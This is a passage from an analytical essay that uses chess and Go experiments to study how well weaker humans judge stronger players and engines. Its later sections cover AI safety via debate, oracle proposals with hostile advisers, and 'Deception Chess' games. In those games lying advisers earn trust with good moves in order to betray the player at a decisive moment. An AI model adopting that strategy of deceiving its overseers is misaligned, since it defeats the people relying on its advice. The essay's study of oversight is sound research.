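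These problems mostly make the players look worse than they are. However, the positions came from games between human professionals and were full of patterns that experts know, whereas a superhuman engine may steer a game towards much less familiar positions. The participants were also neutral. A player judging her own game has hopes and fears about the result, and Fan Hui blamed one of Lee Sedol's retreats in game 5 on a false sense of being ahead.

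Chassy and colleagues recorded each verdict and how long it took, but did not ask players how sure they were. The experiment therefore can't show whether a master knows which of her quick verdicts to distrust. Research on this kind of self-monitoring is uncommon. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that ten dealt with reflection, confidence or other kinds of self-monitoring. Eight of those involved human players. Sixty-three studies dealt with choosing a move, which is much easier to score.

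### Human or machine?

In 1948, two years before he published his better-known test of machine intelligence, Alan Turing described a version in which the judge plays chess against a hidden opponent. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) discusses why he specified that the human opponent should be "a rather poor" player. One plausible reason is that no machine of the time could have passed for a good one. Today, an engine that plays its best may be recognizable because it plays too well.

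Eisma, Koerts and de Winter (2024), in *Turing Tests in Chess*, ran a modern version at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 participants had an average blitz rating of 1564 on the Lichess scale, which is ordinary club strength. Each played eight games, with five minutes per side for the whole game, and met each of four opponents twice:

- a human rated about 1136
- Maia, an engine trained to imitate human players, in its version for a rating of about 1100
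- Stockfish 16 weakened to level 4 out of 20
- Stockfish 16 at full strength

Every game began at move 10 from a roughly equal position. An experimenter entered the opponent's moves at a steady ten seconds each, so that speed would not reveal an engine. Participants knew their main task was to identify the opponent, not to win, but they did not know how many opponents would be engines. They thought aloud as they played.

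Maia and the weakened Stockfish make mistakes for different reasons. The weakened Stockfish is a very strong engine that occasionally plays one of its lower-ranked moves, so it mixes excellent play with errors few people would make. Maia is a neural network trained on 12 million human games at its level to predict a person's next move. It does not search ahead, and it tends to make mistakes in the same positions as people of that strength.

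| Opponent | Called an engine | Called a human | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 14 | 34 | 71% |
| Maia | 15 | 33 | 31% |
| Weakened Stockfish | 30 | 18 | 63% |
| Full-strength Stockfish | 36 | 12 | 75% |

Participants were right in 115 of the 192 games, or 60%. They could have scored 75% by answering "engine" every time, but they had no way of knowing that, and they gave the two possible answers almost equally often.

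Participants suspected Maia of being an engine 15 times and the real human opponent 14 times, so this experiment gives no evidence that they could tell the two apart. But with only 48 games against each opponent, it could easily have missed a real difference of 15 percentage points. Participants called the weakened Stockfish an engine about twice as often as they did the human, which suggests that its odd mistakes gave it away to some extent.

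After each game, participants rated their confidence in their answer from 1 to 7. The average ratings were about the same for all four opponents, though slightly higher for full-strength Stockfish. Participants were about as confident after playing Maia, when they were usually wrong, as after playing the human, when they were usually right. This is unsurprising, since they couldn't tell Maia from a person, but it means they couldn't use their confidence to detect the mistake.

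### The cues players used

Before the games, participants said they would look for strange moves, needless sacrifices, very precise tactics and quick replies in difficult positions. The steady ten-second rhythm meant they could not use reply speed. Afterwards, they said they had recognised full-strength Stockfish by its deep calculation and the obvious captures it declined. Against the human and Maia, they pointed to blunders and missed chances as signs of a person.

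Participants often drew opposite conclusions from the same kind of evidence. Some took the human's simple mistakes and waiting moves as signs of a low-quality engine, while others decided that the weakened Stockfish must be human because it missed a checkmate. Their reading of a blunder depended on whether they believed that computers don't blunder or knew that programmers make them do so. They used words such as "weird" and "unexpected" most often about games against the weakened Stockfish, so they did notice something unusual about it even when they explained it differently. These accounts are approximate because Eisma and colleagues had a language model summarise the written reasons, and participants gave reasons for only some of the games.

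Participants could have produced most of these results with a much simpler rule, answering "engine" whenever they were losing badly and "human" whenever they were winning. Someone following this rule would identify full-strength Stockfish, mistake Maia for a person and be unsure about the weakened Stockfish, which was slightly stronger than the average participant. The average participant was rated more than 400 points above both the human and Maia, which corresponds to an expected score of about 92%. Eisma and colleagues acknowledge that these differences in strength may have influenced the answers. No participant faced a strong human, so nobody had the chance to mistake one for an engine, as someone following this rule would.

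The rule could also explain why stronger participants tended to be better at identifying full-strength Stockfish and worse at identifying Maia, though neither correlation was statistically significant with 24 people. A strong player who loses easily would suspect an engine, because few humans could beat them that way, while one who wins easily would take the opponent for an ordinary weak player. Eisma and colleagues favour a different explanation, that stronger players are better at recognising human-like moves but didn't realise an engine could produce them. An experiment with opponents of equal strength could decide between the two explanations.

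In 12 games, participants took full-strength Stockfish for a person. To a player rated 1564, a human master 800 points higher and the best engine in the world look much the same. The rating formula predicts that she would score about one point in a hundred games against the master and practically nothing against Stockfish, so she can't tell from two short games which one she is facing. She may well notice that the opponent is far better than she is without having any idea how much better.

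### Newer human-like engines

Chess engines can now closely match the strength of their human opponents. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) introduced Allie, an engine trained on 91 million human games. Allie predicts which move a person would choose, how long they would think about it and when they would resign. It also searches further ahead in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer. Versions of Allie and Maia played 7,483 online games against 2,412 people of many strengths. The best version of Allie performed within about 49 rating points of its opponents on average. Against players rated around 2500, it performed at 2528, while Maia performed at 2138.

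In surveys after the games, 28.9% of respondents strongly agreed that Allie was human-like, compared with 24.8% for Maia. But everyone knew they were playing a bot, which probably affected what they noticed. For example, players often complained about Allie's blunders late in the game, even though its predictions of human moves became more accurate towards the end. One player rated about 2000 criticised its willingness to exchange pieces when it was behind, but admitted that he would probably have suspected nothing in a normal game. Zhang and colleagues say that a proper Turing test, in which players don't know what they are facing, is still to be done.

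Imitation has improved since then. In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report that Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human moves on a standard set of blitz positions, compared with 55.9% for the best version of Allie and 51.6% for the original Maia. Even a perfect imitator would fall well short of 100%, because two people with the same rating often choose different moves. *Otter* (2026) and *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) describe engines that also take account of the clock. The engine in the second paper is more accurate than Maia-3 by 1.3 percentage points overall and by 4.9 points when the player is nearly out of time. In Go, a version of KataGo imitates human players of a chosen strength and era. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on adding human-like move choice to engines, uses it for its Go experiments.

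These figures measure how often an engine picks the move that a person played, not whether an opponent would notice anything odd over a whole game. An engine could match most moves and still be detected because of one strange sacrifice, or match fewer and never arouse suspicion. Maia-3 is probably no easier to detect than the version that went unnoticed in Delft, but the move-matching scores alone can't establish this.

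### Spotting a machine, a stronger player or a lost position

Recognising that an opponent is a machine, recognising that it is stronger, and knowing that one is losing are separate judgements. Maia is a machine, but most of the Delft participants were better than it, whereas a human grandmaster would have been stronger than all of them. A player who receives a handicap may also be ahead of a much stronger opponent for a long time.

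In the Delft experiment, which tested directly whether players could recognise a machine, participants also rated how strong their opponent had seemed on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated full-strength Stockfish strongest, then the weakened version, with the human and Maia below both. That ordering is correct, but they gave the ratings after the game, when they had usually seen who won. Their behaviour during play is slightly better evidence. They generally spent longer on each move against full-strength Stockfish, and stronger participants moved faster against the human, so at least some seem to have adjusted to the opponent before the game was over. But a hard position would also slow a player down, whatever she thought of her opponent.

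Nobody in Delft had to say during the game who was ahead. Holding and Chassy's team asked that question, but about positions from other people's games, where there was no opponent to judge. This usefully separates the ability to read the board from knowledge of who is playing, but it leaves out everything else that might help or mislead a player in her own game, including her plans, her memory of earlier moves and her opinion of the opponent.

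None of these experiments measured whether a person playing an unknown and much stronger opponent notices that she is losing, or how many moves it takes her. The Delft data could give at least a rough estimate of the delay. Participants talked about what they saw as they played, and Stockfish 16.1 scored every position after the games, so what they said about their chances could be compared with the engine's score at the same moment. Eisma and colleagues used the transcripts only to count words and expressions of surprise.

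A purpose-built experiment could pause each game at preset move numbers and ask the player which side is ahead and how sure she is. The opponents could include a strong human, Allie set to the player's own level, and full-strength Stockfish, all with the same delay before each move. In some games, the stronger side would start a piece down, to identify players who assume that a strong opponent is winning.

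## Surveys and game records: how well players know their own strength and chances

Tournament chess players get unusually good feedback about how strong they are. After every rated game they can see their public rating rise or fall, and many have followed it for decades. If feedback alone taught people to judge their own ability, these players' estimates should be close to accurate.

Heck, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,388 rated players from 22 countries for *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback*. The players were aged 5 to 88 and had an average of 18.8 years of tournament experience. According to Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn't necessarily dent people's overconfidence*, each player reported a current rating, estimated their true level, and predicted their results in imaginary ten-game matches against opponents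 of different strengths.

On average, players put their true level 89 points above their actual rating. About 60% thought their rating was too low, four times as many as thought it was too high, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don’t Dent Positive Self-Assessments*. The Elo formula turns the 89 points into an expected score against someone with the same rating:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-89/400}} = \frac{1}{1.599} \approx 0.625$$

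So the average player expected to score a little over six points out of ten in a match where the ratings predict five. Heck and colleagues describe this as outscoring an equal by nearly 2 to 1, although a 62.5% score is a ratio of 5 to 3. The match predictions were about the same, with players of average rating expecting to win six games in ten against an equal. This agreement matters because a player might take "true level" to mean her level on a good day, and a predicted match score leaves less room for that interpretation.

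The lowest-rated players overestimated themselves the most, and the top-rated players were about right. Part of that difference may come from luck, which affects every rating. A group of low-rated players will include some who are on a bad run and are stronger than their ratings. But good and bad luck should roughly cancel across the whole sample, so luck can't explain the average overestimate of 89 points. Heck told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, that the size of the gap was one of the most surprising findings.

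### Are the players just underrated?

Only 11.3% of overconfident chess players had reached the level they claimed when Heck and colleagues looked at their ratings again a year later. The researchers were testing players' usual explanation, which is that ratings lag behind ability, so someone who has improved since last year knows she is stronger before her rating rises.

That figure is weaker evidence against players' self-assessments than it looks, because ratings move slowly. For most established players, the international federation changes the rating by 20 times the difference between the actual and expected score. A player who is 89 points better than her rating will gain about 2.5 points per game against opponents at her published level, and less as the gap closes. After 20 games she will still be about 50 points short. An occasional tournament player could therefore be right about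 her strength and still fail the one-year test.

A better answer is that ratings are relative. If everyone in a pool were underrated by 89 points, two players with the same rating would still score 50% against each other on average. If both expect to score six out of ten, at least one is wrong. Underrating could explain the survey results only if respondents were improving at the expense of players who didn't respond. That may be true of some of the children, but the average respondent had been playing for nearly 19 years, and the pattern appeared in every sociodemographic group that Heck and colleagues examined. Improving players probably account for only a small part of the gap.

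Two earlier studies found much the same optimism. Park and Santos-Pinto (2010), in *Overconfidence in tournaments*, asked chess and poker players to forecast their tournament finishes. Both groups overestimated how well they would do, but the chess players' forecasts were informed guesses, while the poker players' were close to random. Simons (2013), in *Unskilled and optimistic*, found that bridge players knew how they ranked against each other and still predicted better results than they got.

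None of these surveys asked about engines. Against a superhuman opponent, an 89-point error makes little practical difference. A player who is 846 points weaker can expect to score one point in about 131 games. If she thinks the gap is only 757 points, she will expect one in about 79. Her estimate of her score is about two thirds too high, but she still knows she is going to lose. The error matters more when the contest looks close, for instance when the engine starts a piece down.

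### Thinking time, resignations and draws

Unlike a survey about general ability, game records can show whether players notice trouble as it happens. Sunde and colleagues found that longer thought is associated with worse moves in both slow and faster games. In rapid chess, with 10 to 60 minutes per player, each extra minute of thought is associated with a 13.4 percentage point lower chance of playing the engine's first choice. In blitz, with 3 to 10 minutes per player, ten extra seconds are associated with a drop of about 11 points.

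Those numbers look very different mainly because a minute is a large share of a player's time in blitz. When the researchers sorted each format's moves into ten groups by thinking time, the decline from the quickest group to the slowest was fairly steady and similar in all three formats. So the result doesn't just come from players making obvious recaptures quickly. The researchers also found no evidence that the pattern varied with playing strength, but their sample included only professional-level players.

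*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020) examined more than 100,000 moves from about 2,000 tournament games. The professionals spent longer on positions that took the engine more computation and on those where the best two moves were nearly equal. They moved faster when they were well ahead or well behind, probably because they could tell that the game was nearly decided, though a lopsided position may also offer fewer moves worth thinking about.

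A player's hesitation can warn her only about difficulties she notices. She may play a losing move in three seconds because it looks natural, and an average over 200,000 moves is little help in estimating how often that happens. This is a serious limit for an overseer, who has no reason to stop and think about a move that seems harmless. AlphaGo's quiet moves sometimes seemed harmless to its opponents and commentators.

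Resigning is a more explicit judgement, since a player who resigns declares that she has no realistic chance. An engine can score the final position afterwards and expose a mistake like Kasparov's against Deep Blue. Checking every resigned game in a database this way would show how often players make this mistake. The opposite mistake, playing on without realising that the game is lost, would be much harder to count, because a player who knows she is lost may sensibly continue in the hope of a blunder. Draw offers are also hard to grade, because a player who takes a draw in a position that the engine scores as winning may have good reason to doubt that she could win it.

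### Positions that are equal only for engines

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, tested whether the two sides score equally in human games from positions that an engine rates as equal. He took 1,661 common opening positions that Stockfish 18 scored within 10 centipawns of zero after a deep search, and collected 16.1 million occurrences of them in Lichess games from October 2025.

For each game, Park calculated White's expected score from the two players' ratings and the time limit, then subtracted it from the actual result. The average of these differences is the position's skew. If White's expected score is 52% and White actually scores 57%, the skew is +0.05.

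A single position's skew could be due to chance, so Park split the accounts at random into two groups and measured each skew twice, using only games in which both players belonged to the same group. In 1,237 of the positions, or 74%, the skew was in the same direction in both groups, towards White in 566 and towards Black in 671. He then compared positions only with others from the same opening family. A position whose skew was 0.10 above its family's average in one group was about 0.07 above it in the other, and sampling noise explains most of the difference. The pattern was still there in June 2026, including among accounts that hadn't appeared in the October games.

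The typical skew is only about two percentage points. In 71 positions it reached at least five points in both groups, roughly the effect of a 50-point rating difference. The largest skews were worth 150 rating points or more. Some of these positions are sharp gambits, but others are quiet, with no obvious tactics.

Differences in Stockfish's evaluations within the 10-centipawn band explained only about 2% of the variation within opening families, and Leela Chess Zero also rated all but one of the positions as level. So small advantages in engine evaluation probably don't explain the skews.

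The skewed results may not come from the positions themselves either. People who choose a gambit have usually studied it, and their opponents often haven't. Comparing positions within the same opening family removes some of this effect, but players also specialise in particular lines within a family. In the 71 most skewed positions, the side with the worse results took about 4.2 seconds over its move and the other side 2.5, against 3.2 in comparable neutral positions. But players would slow down whether the position was harder for them or they didn't know the line. Park plans a randomised experiment, with players assigned to each side, to separate the two explanations.

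Either way, an experimenter who marks a player wrong for preferring Black in an "equal" position may be penalising a good forecast of human results. This could also apply to the timed position judgements in the Chassy experiment, though a skew of two points is too small to explain errors of more than one step on a seven-step scale. Park's positions all come from the opening, and three quarters of their occurrences were in blitz games, so the skews could be larger in complicated middlegames.

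An engine's score can also mispredict the result of a game between engines. In April 2025 Stockfish evaluated a position against Leela as an almost certain win. Leela then gave up its queen to set up a fortress, an arrangement the stronger side can't break into, and the game ended in a draw. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) comments that a human can readily see what Stockfish missed. This is one of the rarer cases in which a person looking at the board would have corrected the engine.

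### Starting a piece down

Removing a piece from the engine's side creates a far larger gap between the score and the likely result. Ordinary engines are not at their best in these games because they judge each move by the opponent's strongest reply. If every move loses against perfect play, they have little basis for choosing the one that a person would find hardest to answer. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a post on Lichess, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where choosing at random can't be exploited but also fails to exploit an opponent's bad habits.

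The Leela project first dealt with this by using a setting called contempt, which makes the engine treat its opponent as weaker. It later trained a separate network on games in which White was the stronger player, as Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) explains. The resulting bots play anyone who challenges them on Lichess. Their results against strong players include the following, where "3 min + 2 s" means three minutes for the game plus two seconds for each move:

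| Piece missing | Opponent | Date | Human's time | Leela's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara | March 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3 of 10 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 2024 | 15 min + 10 s | 15 of 18 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | December 2024 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9.5 of 14 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | January 2025 | 60 min + 30 s | 3.5 of 8 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana | January 2025 | 3 min + 2 s | 8.5 of 9 |
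| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | May 2025 | Blitz | 14 of 16 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | February to December 2025 | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 44.5 of 59 |
| Rook | 17 players rated 1900 to 2463 | November 2025 | 90 min + 30 s | 22 of 31 |
| Queen, for the opponent's knight | Jeffery Xiong | Early 2026 | 3 min + 1 s | 14 of 34 |

Navara easily beat the first version, but Liang, whose rating was almost identical, lost clearly nine months later. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the change to the specialised network. Leela Chess Zero's *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) had already reported the one-sided result against Lenderman, in unofficial games. An ordinary engine would have evaluated the side with the extra knight as winning at the start of every knight-odds game, which was a fair forecast of Navara's result but badly wrong about Liang's.

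Thinking time makes an even bigger difference. Caruana, then number two in the world, scored half a point in nine blitz games, but Benjamin, rated about 300 points lower, won his match with an hour per game. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the details from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the bots. Benjamin won the first two games, lost one and drew five. After the first day, the team raised Leela's search limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions per move, and Leela won the rest of the match by a point, though Kaufman acknowledged this could be coincidence. Even with the higher limit, Leela took only about a second and a half per move.

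The most careful of these tests took place at a chess club in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 games at rook odds, with prize money, 90 minutes per player and enough supervision to rule out cheating. Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a single home computer. It won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In ordinary chess, many players resign when they are a rook down, and Kaufman notes that for decades everyone assumed a master with an extra rook could beat any engine.

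He also found that nobody won with a Lichess accuracy score below 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. He concludes that winning requires nearly perfect play, which is probably too strong. Lichess bases accuracy on changes in the win percentage, and a small mistake hardly changes it when a player is a rook up, so a high score is easier to get than usual. But the losers' scores do suggest that they lost through a few serious errors in otherwise decent games.

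The eight draws give some evidence of how players judged their own chances. Leela is configured for an opponent who would score 50% at the given handicap, so when the opening goes well for the human, the bot often allows a draw by repetition. Weaker players tended to accept, while stronger ones played on. Humans won only five of the 23 decisive games, so on these figures a draw was a good result, even though an engine would mark taking one with an extra rook as a blunder. The players who accepted seem to have had a more accurate view of their chances than the engine's score would have given them.

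### Guessing the size of the gap

Strong players have generally underestimated the handicap they would need. In *How I Managed to Finally Beat LeelaKnightOdds With Black*, a Dutch player describes how his club teammates, most of them rated 2200 or higher, laughed when they first heard about the bot that starts without a queen. They took turns playing it at fast time limits and lost the first three games.

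The players misjudged how much a queen is worth against an engine, and an 89-point overestimate of their own strength can't explain that mistake. They probably knew roughly how good they were, and they certainly knew that engines are better than people. But all their experience of being a queen up came from games against humans, who usually resign or collapse, so they had learned little about facing an engine that creates new problems on every move. For an overseer, this error is more worrying than overestimating her own strength, because better knowledge of her own rating would not fix it.

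Kaufman later offered a prize to the first strong titled player who could make a plus score against Leela when it gave up its queen for a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that titled players played more than 400 games at the slower of the two time limits. Only Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, finished ahead. He won by 20 points to 14 after a losing first day. Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so one extra second per move helped a great deal. Kaufman acknowledges that the bot would do noticeably worse with more time on the clock.

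He estimates that in slow games a player needs a rating of about 2400 for an even match at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds. Adding the project's rule of thumb, 70 rating points for each point of material, to these figures does not give the engine's full strength. The rule makes a knight worth 210 points, which would put Leela at 2810 without a handicap. That is about Carlsen's rating, and he would have no realistic chance against Leela on equal terms. The rule describes the steps between one large handicap and the next, and giving up the first piece evidently weakens the engine by far more than the rule implies.

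Go players can measure this gap in handicap stones. Before strong programs existed, professionals often guessed how many stones they would need against a perfect player, and they usually said two to four. Games against programs suggest that this guess was reasonable. Lee Sedol took two stones in two of his three retirement games against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, winning one and losing one. Shin Jinseo also took two stones against KataGo in 2026, winning two games and losing one.

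Five games are too few to give a precise number. Neither program plays perfectly, so the distance to perfect play must be greater than the distance to the program. Shin had also spent years learning from engines, unlike the professionals who made the guesses. Still, Go professionals seem to have guessed more accurately than chess players did about queen odds. One reason may be that they give and take handicap stones throughout their training, so they know from experience how a lead shrinks against a stronger player.

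Handicap stones measure the gap in strength only when both sides play more or less normally. People have beaten superhuman Go programs even after giving them nine stones, by using the cyclic attack, which exploits errors in how programs evaluate ring-shaped groups.

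## Experiments with stronger advisers, some of them lying

A player who can't judge a stronger player's moves may still learn something from two strong players who disagree. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with Go. If AlphaZero recommends a move, a novice can't tell whether it is good. But she can ask a second copy of AlphaZero for the best reply, ask the first copy to answer that, and continue until the game ends. Then she can count the score, which requires knowing the rules but not judging any of the moves.

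### Following one line to the end

In the general version, two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the one that said the most true and useful things as the winner, and the other loses. The full reason for an answer may be a very large tree of arguments and counterarguments, but the debate follows only one path through it. That path is evidence about the whole tree because either side would have left it wherever it had a better argument.

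Irving and colleagues show how much this could add in principle. Let *H* be a check that the judge can carry out quickly on a question *q*. With one adviser, she can verify a proposed solution *x*. With a second adviser who tries to refute the first, she can settle questions of the form

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q, x, y)$$

which means that there is a statement *x* that she would still accept after hearing any reply *y*. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, perfect debaters could settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves is one such problem.

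In a simpler example, a debater misstates how many prime numbers there are below a billion. To support her total, she must also misstate the count for at least one half of that range. Her opponent picks a half with a wrong count, she splits it again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check without their help.

The argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments. It also requires debaters of similar strength, since a much stronger liar could make claims that the honest debater can't refute. Two copies of one program are equally strong, but they have the same blind spots. AlphaGo's search apparently almost ignored Lee Sedol's move 78 in game 4, so a second copy arguing Lee's side would probably not have suggested it.

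Another difficulty is that the original debate scheme assumed the honest side could simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real system could do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even against a liar who can use exponentially many.

Some lines of play are too long to finish in a debate, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits this and can show it. In a debate limited to 100 moves, one side might claim that the game can't be decided within the limit. The two then play on, with that side trying to hold out and the other trying to win quickly. If the game is still going after 100 moves, the claim was right and the judge has learned that she can't settle the question.

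The problem is worse when the line stops at a position the judge can't evaluate. Chess players rarely analyse a disputed move to checkmate. They give five or six moves and then say that White has the better endgame or enough compensation for a pawn, and checking that takes expertise the judge lacks. In the Chassy experiment, even strong players often misjudged positions at a glance. Irving and colleagues accept that some debates will end in honest ignorance, but they worry that a debater might mislead the judge.

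### How little one move reveals

Playing a line to the end takes time, so a player with an adviser will usually have to judge the advice by individual moves. A rough calculation from an online discussion of such experiments suggests that she would learn little from any one move. If a 300-point rating difference is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well, nine or ten such steps separate a weak player rated 800 from the best engines, rated about 3500.

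Suppose a game consists of 30 independent, equally important moves. The stronger player's advantage grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root. A single move therefore separates the players about 5.5 times (√30) less clearly than a whole game does, and the nine or ten steps shrink to fewer than two. A 300-point gap, which normally gives an expected score of 85%, would look like a 55-point gap, which gives 58%. Even this small difference assumes the player can tell which of two moves is better.

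In most positions in real chess, several moves are about equally good, so a master and an engine may recommend any of them. A few moves decide the game, and an adviser's strength shows mainly in those.

Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, measured this difference in simulated games. Two copies of Stockfish, both weakened to a rating of 1500, played each other, and a full-strength copy chose a fixed number of White's moves. Without help, White scored about 0.51 points per game.

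| Moves chosen by the strong engine | White's score, random moments | White's score, well-chosen moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 |

The last two figures in the right-hand column come from a simpler way of choosing the moments, so they probably understate the possible gain. A single well-timed move raised White's score more than five moves at random moments did, which brought it to only 0.585. With one well-timed move, White scored like a player rated about 150 points above the opponent.

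Human players would gain less because they are worse at turning a good position into a win. Keren suggests subtracting 0.08, which puts the score with one well-chosen move at about 0.63. This adjustment is crude, since the difference ranged from 0.02 to 0.17 when he compared engines with people in similar positions.

A player who asks a brilliant adviser for help at random moments will therefore see little benefit and may underrate the adviser. Asking whenever she hesitates would probably work better. Keren studied only good advice, but the same unevenness should help a lying adviser, who could recommend sound moves nearly all the time and give a bad one only in a position that matters.

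### When good advice proves nothing

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes training chess engines as advisers, some of which want the player to lose. It calls these advisers oracles, meaning AIs that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. At the start of a game, a player would receive either a friendly oracle that wants her to win or a hostile one that wants her to lose. She would know the probability of each, set so that ignoring all the advice is better than following all of it. The researchers would then look for the lowest probability of a friendly oracle at which she still gains by following the advice selectively. The paper reports no results.

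They explain the problem of trust with a game about doors. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. The player opens two doors, and before each choice the oracle, which knows what is behind them, recommends one. As long as friendly oracles aren't too rare, the player can follow the first recommendation. A friendly oracle will lead her to the great prize, but a hostile one never will, because she would gain more from that prize than any later trick could make her lose. If she finds the great prize, she can trust the second recommendation too.

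In a second version, one of the doors hides a trap that does far more harm than the great prize does good, but only if she opens it second. Now a hostile oracle can afford to give away the prize in order to be trusted. If hostile oracles always do this, finding the prize leaves her estimate *p* that the oracle is friendly where it started. With a small prize worth *s* and a trap that costs *T*, following the second recommendation pays only if

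$$p\,s > (1-p)\,T$$

when there are so many doors that choosing one at random is worth about nothing. For a small prize of 1 and a trap costing 100, she would have to be more than 99% sure that the oracle was friendly.

Chess is probably closer to the version with the trap, because one blunder can undo the gains from twenty good moves. But Miller and colleagues point out that the liar risks giving enough good advice to put the player in a position she can win without more help. A friendly oracle may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand in order to keep her trust, because the best move sometimes looks bizarre to a human.

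### Two games of Deception Chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, suggested an experiment with human advisers. It would test whether a weak player does better with advice from several experts, most of them lying, than she does alone. The experiment was meant to represent a plan to use AI systems to help make AI safe without knowing whether those systems are honest.

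Zane, a user of the online forum LessWrong, organised the games. His *Deception Chess* (2023) describes the first, in which he was the honest adviser and two other volunteers, Aphyer and Adam Yedidia, were the liars. The player, Alex, did not know which adviser was honest. Zane wanted an opponent that would normally beat the player and lose to the advisers. The advisers were not supposed to use engines, because they had to explain their own reasoning. Zane also wanted to keep them from playing out whole games for Alex to watch, because people can't test an AI's plan in a copy of the world before carrying it out. The experiment therefore tested explanations without the played-out ending that makes the Go example in the debate argument work.

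Alex's strength was roughly 800 to 900 on the US federation's rating scale, and the advisers' was 1500 to 1600. The opponent was a weak version of the engine Komodo, which Zane estimated at 1200 to 1300. By those estimates, Alex could expect to score about 9% without help. Alex won the game, which took two and a half hours of a three-hour limit. All four people discussed each move in a chat channel.

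He did so while trusting the wrong adviser, and at the end he was 70% sure that Aphyer was the honest one. Aphyer had planned to give good advice for most of the game and betray him later, but the engine played badly and gave away a pawn for nothing at move 28, which left no time for the betrayal. Miller and colleagues had described this risk for liars two years earlier. Aphyer thought he could quite likely have sabotaged Alex if the engine had lasted another 15 moves.

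At move 21, Zane and Adam both recommended an active queen move. Aphyer, a dishonest adviser, also thought it was best, so he argued against it, inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. Alex believed him and played a quieter move. An engine check afterwards showed that the danger was real and the quiet move was the best one available. Aphyer's lie saved Alex from a serious mistake because Aphyer was not good enough at chess to know which advice was harmful, whereas a superhuman liar would rarely get this wrong.

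The most damaging advice that Alex followed was a pawn push at move 17. Adam, who was lying, suggested it, and Zane, the honest adviser, couldn't refute it because he missed the engine's reply. Later, Zane recommended giving up a pawn to reach a simpler endgame that he thought was winning, but everyone else found the idea suspicious. He wondered afterwards whether he should have kept quiet about moves that looked like tricks.

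Alex had deliberately concentrated more on the moves than on working out who was lying. He played only moves that at least one adviser had recommended, treated agreement among all three as a strong signal, and avoided positions that looked risky. He felt he was playing better than usual because he could recognise good moves he wouldn't have thought of. That is encouraging, but he was comparing moves suggested by people about 700 points above him, who were not good enough themselves to see everything that mattered.

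In the second game, the gap between the player and his advisers was wider. The player, Max, was new to chess. His advisers, Conor, Blake and Henri, were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com, and only Conor was honest. The opponent was a weaker version of Komodo with an official rating of 1400, which Zane considered somewhat inflated. At move 22, with time running short, Blake urged Max to take a rook with his knight. Conor insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once. The engine then captured his queen and checkmated him twelve moves after the blunder.

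Afterwards, Max said he was sure that Blake had been lying. He hadn't realised that there were two liars, but when Zane told him, he named Henri as the other with 90% confidence. Max had lost after following an adviser he later identified as a liar, while Alex had won despite trusting one. Perhaps Max became sure about Blake only when he saw the result, or perhaps he already had doubts but had no time to think and took the rook because it looked like a free piece.

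The discussion in the second game was also less useful. The advisers could rarely discuss lines more than a move or two deep with a beginner, so they relied on general principles, and Conor found it hard to make his sound better than anyone else's. One reader concluded that debate fails once the difference in ability is too large, because both sides can appeal to general rules while the right move depends on details the judge can't follow. This matches the failure Irving and colleagues worried about, though a single rushed game can't show that it is unavoidable.

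### What the participants disputed

Max was unfamiliar with chess notation and apparently played the wrong move at least once because of it. Zane considered this and the short time limit flaws in the experiment. Another commenter objected that people who rely on AI advice will also be confused and rushed, and that good advisers should prevent such mistakes. But a player who keeps misreading the notation may lose even if every adviser is honest, and then the result shows nothing about deception. A few games with three honest advisers would have separated the effect of Max's confusion from the effect of deception.

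Readers also questioned the choice of opponent. An ordinary engine set to a low level doesn't set traps for people, so a lying adviser has to talk the player into an active mistake. And because the opponent was supposed to be stronger than the player, a loss was hard to blame on the advice. One reader proposed adding an opponent weaker than the player. A loss to that opponent would be strong evidence that bad advice had done harm, though a win would prove little.

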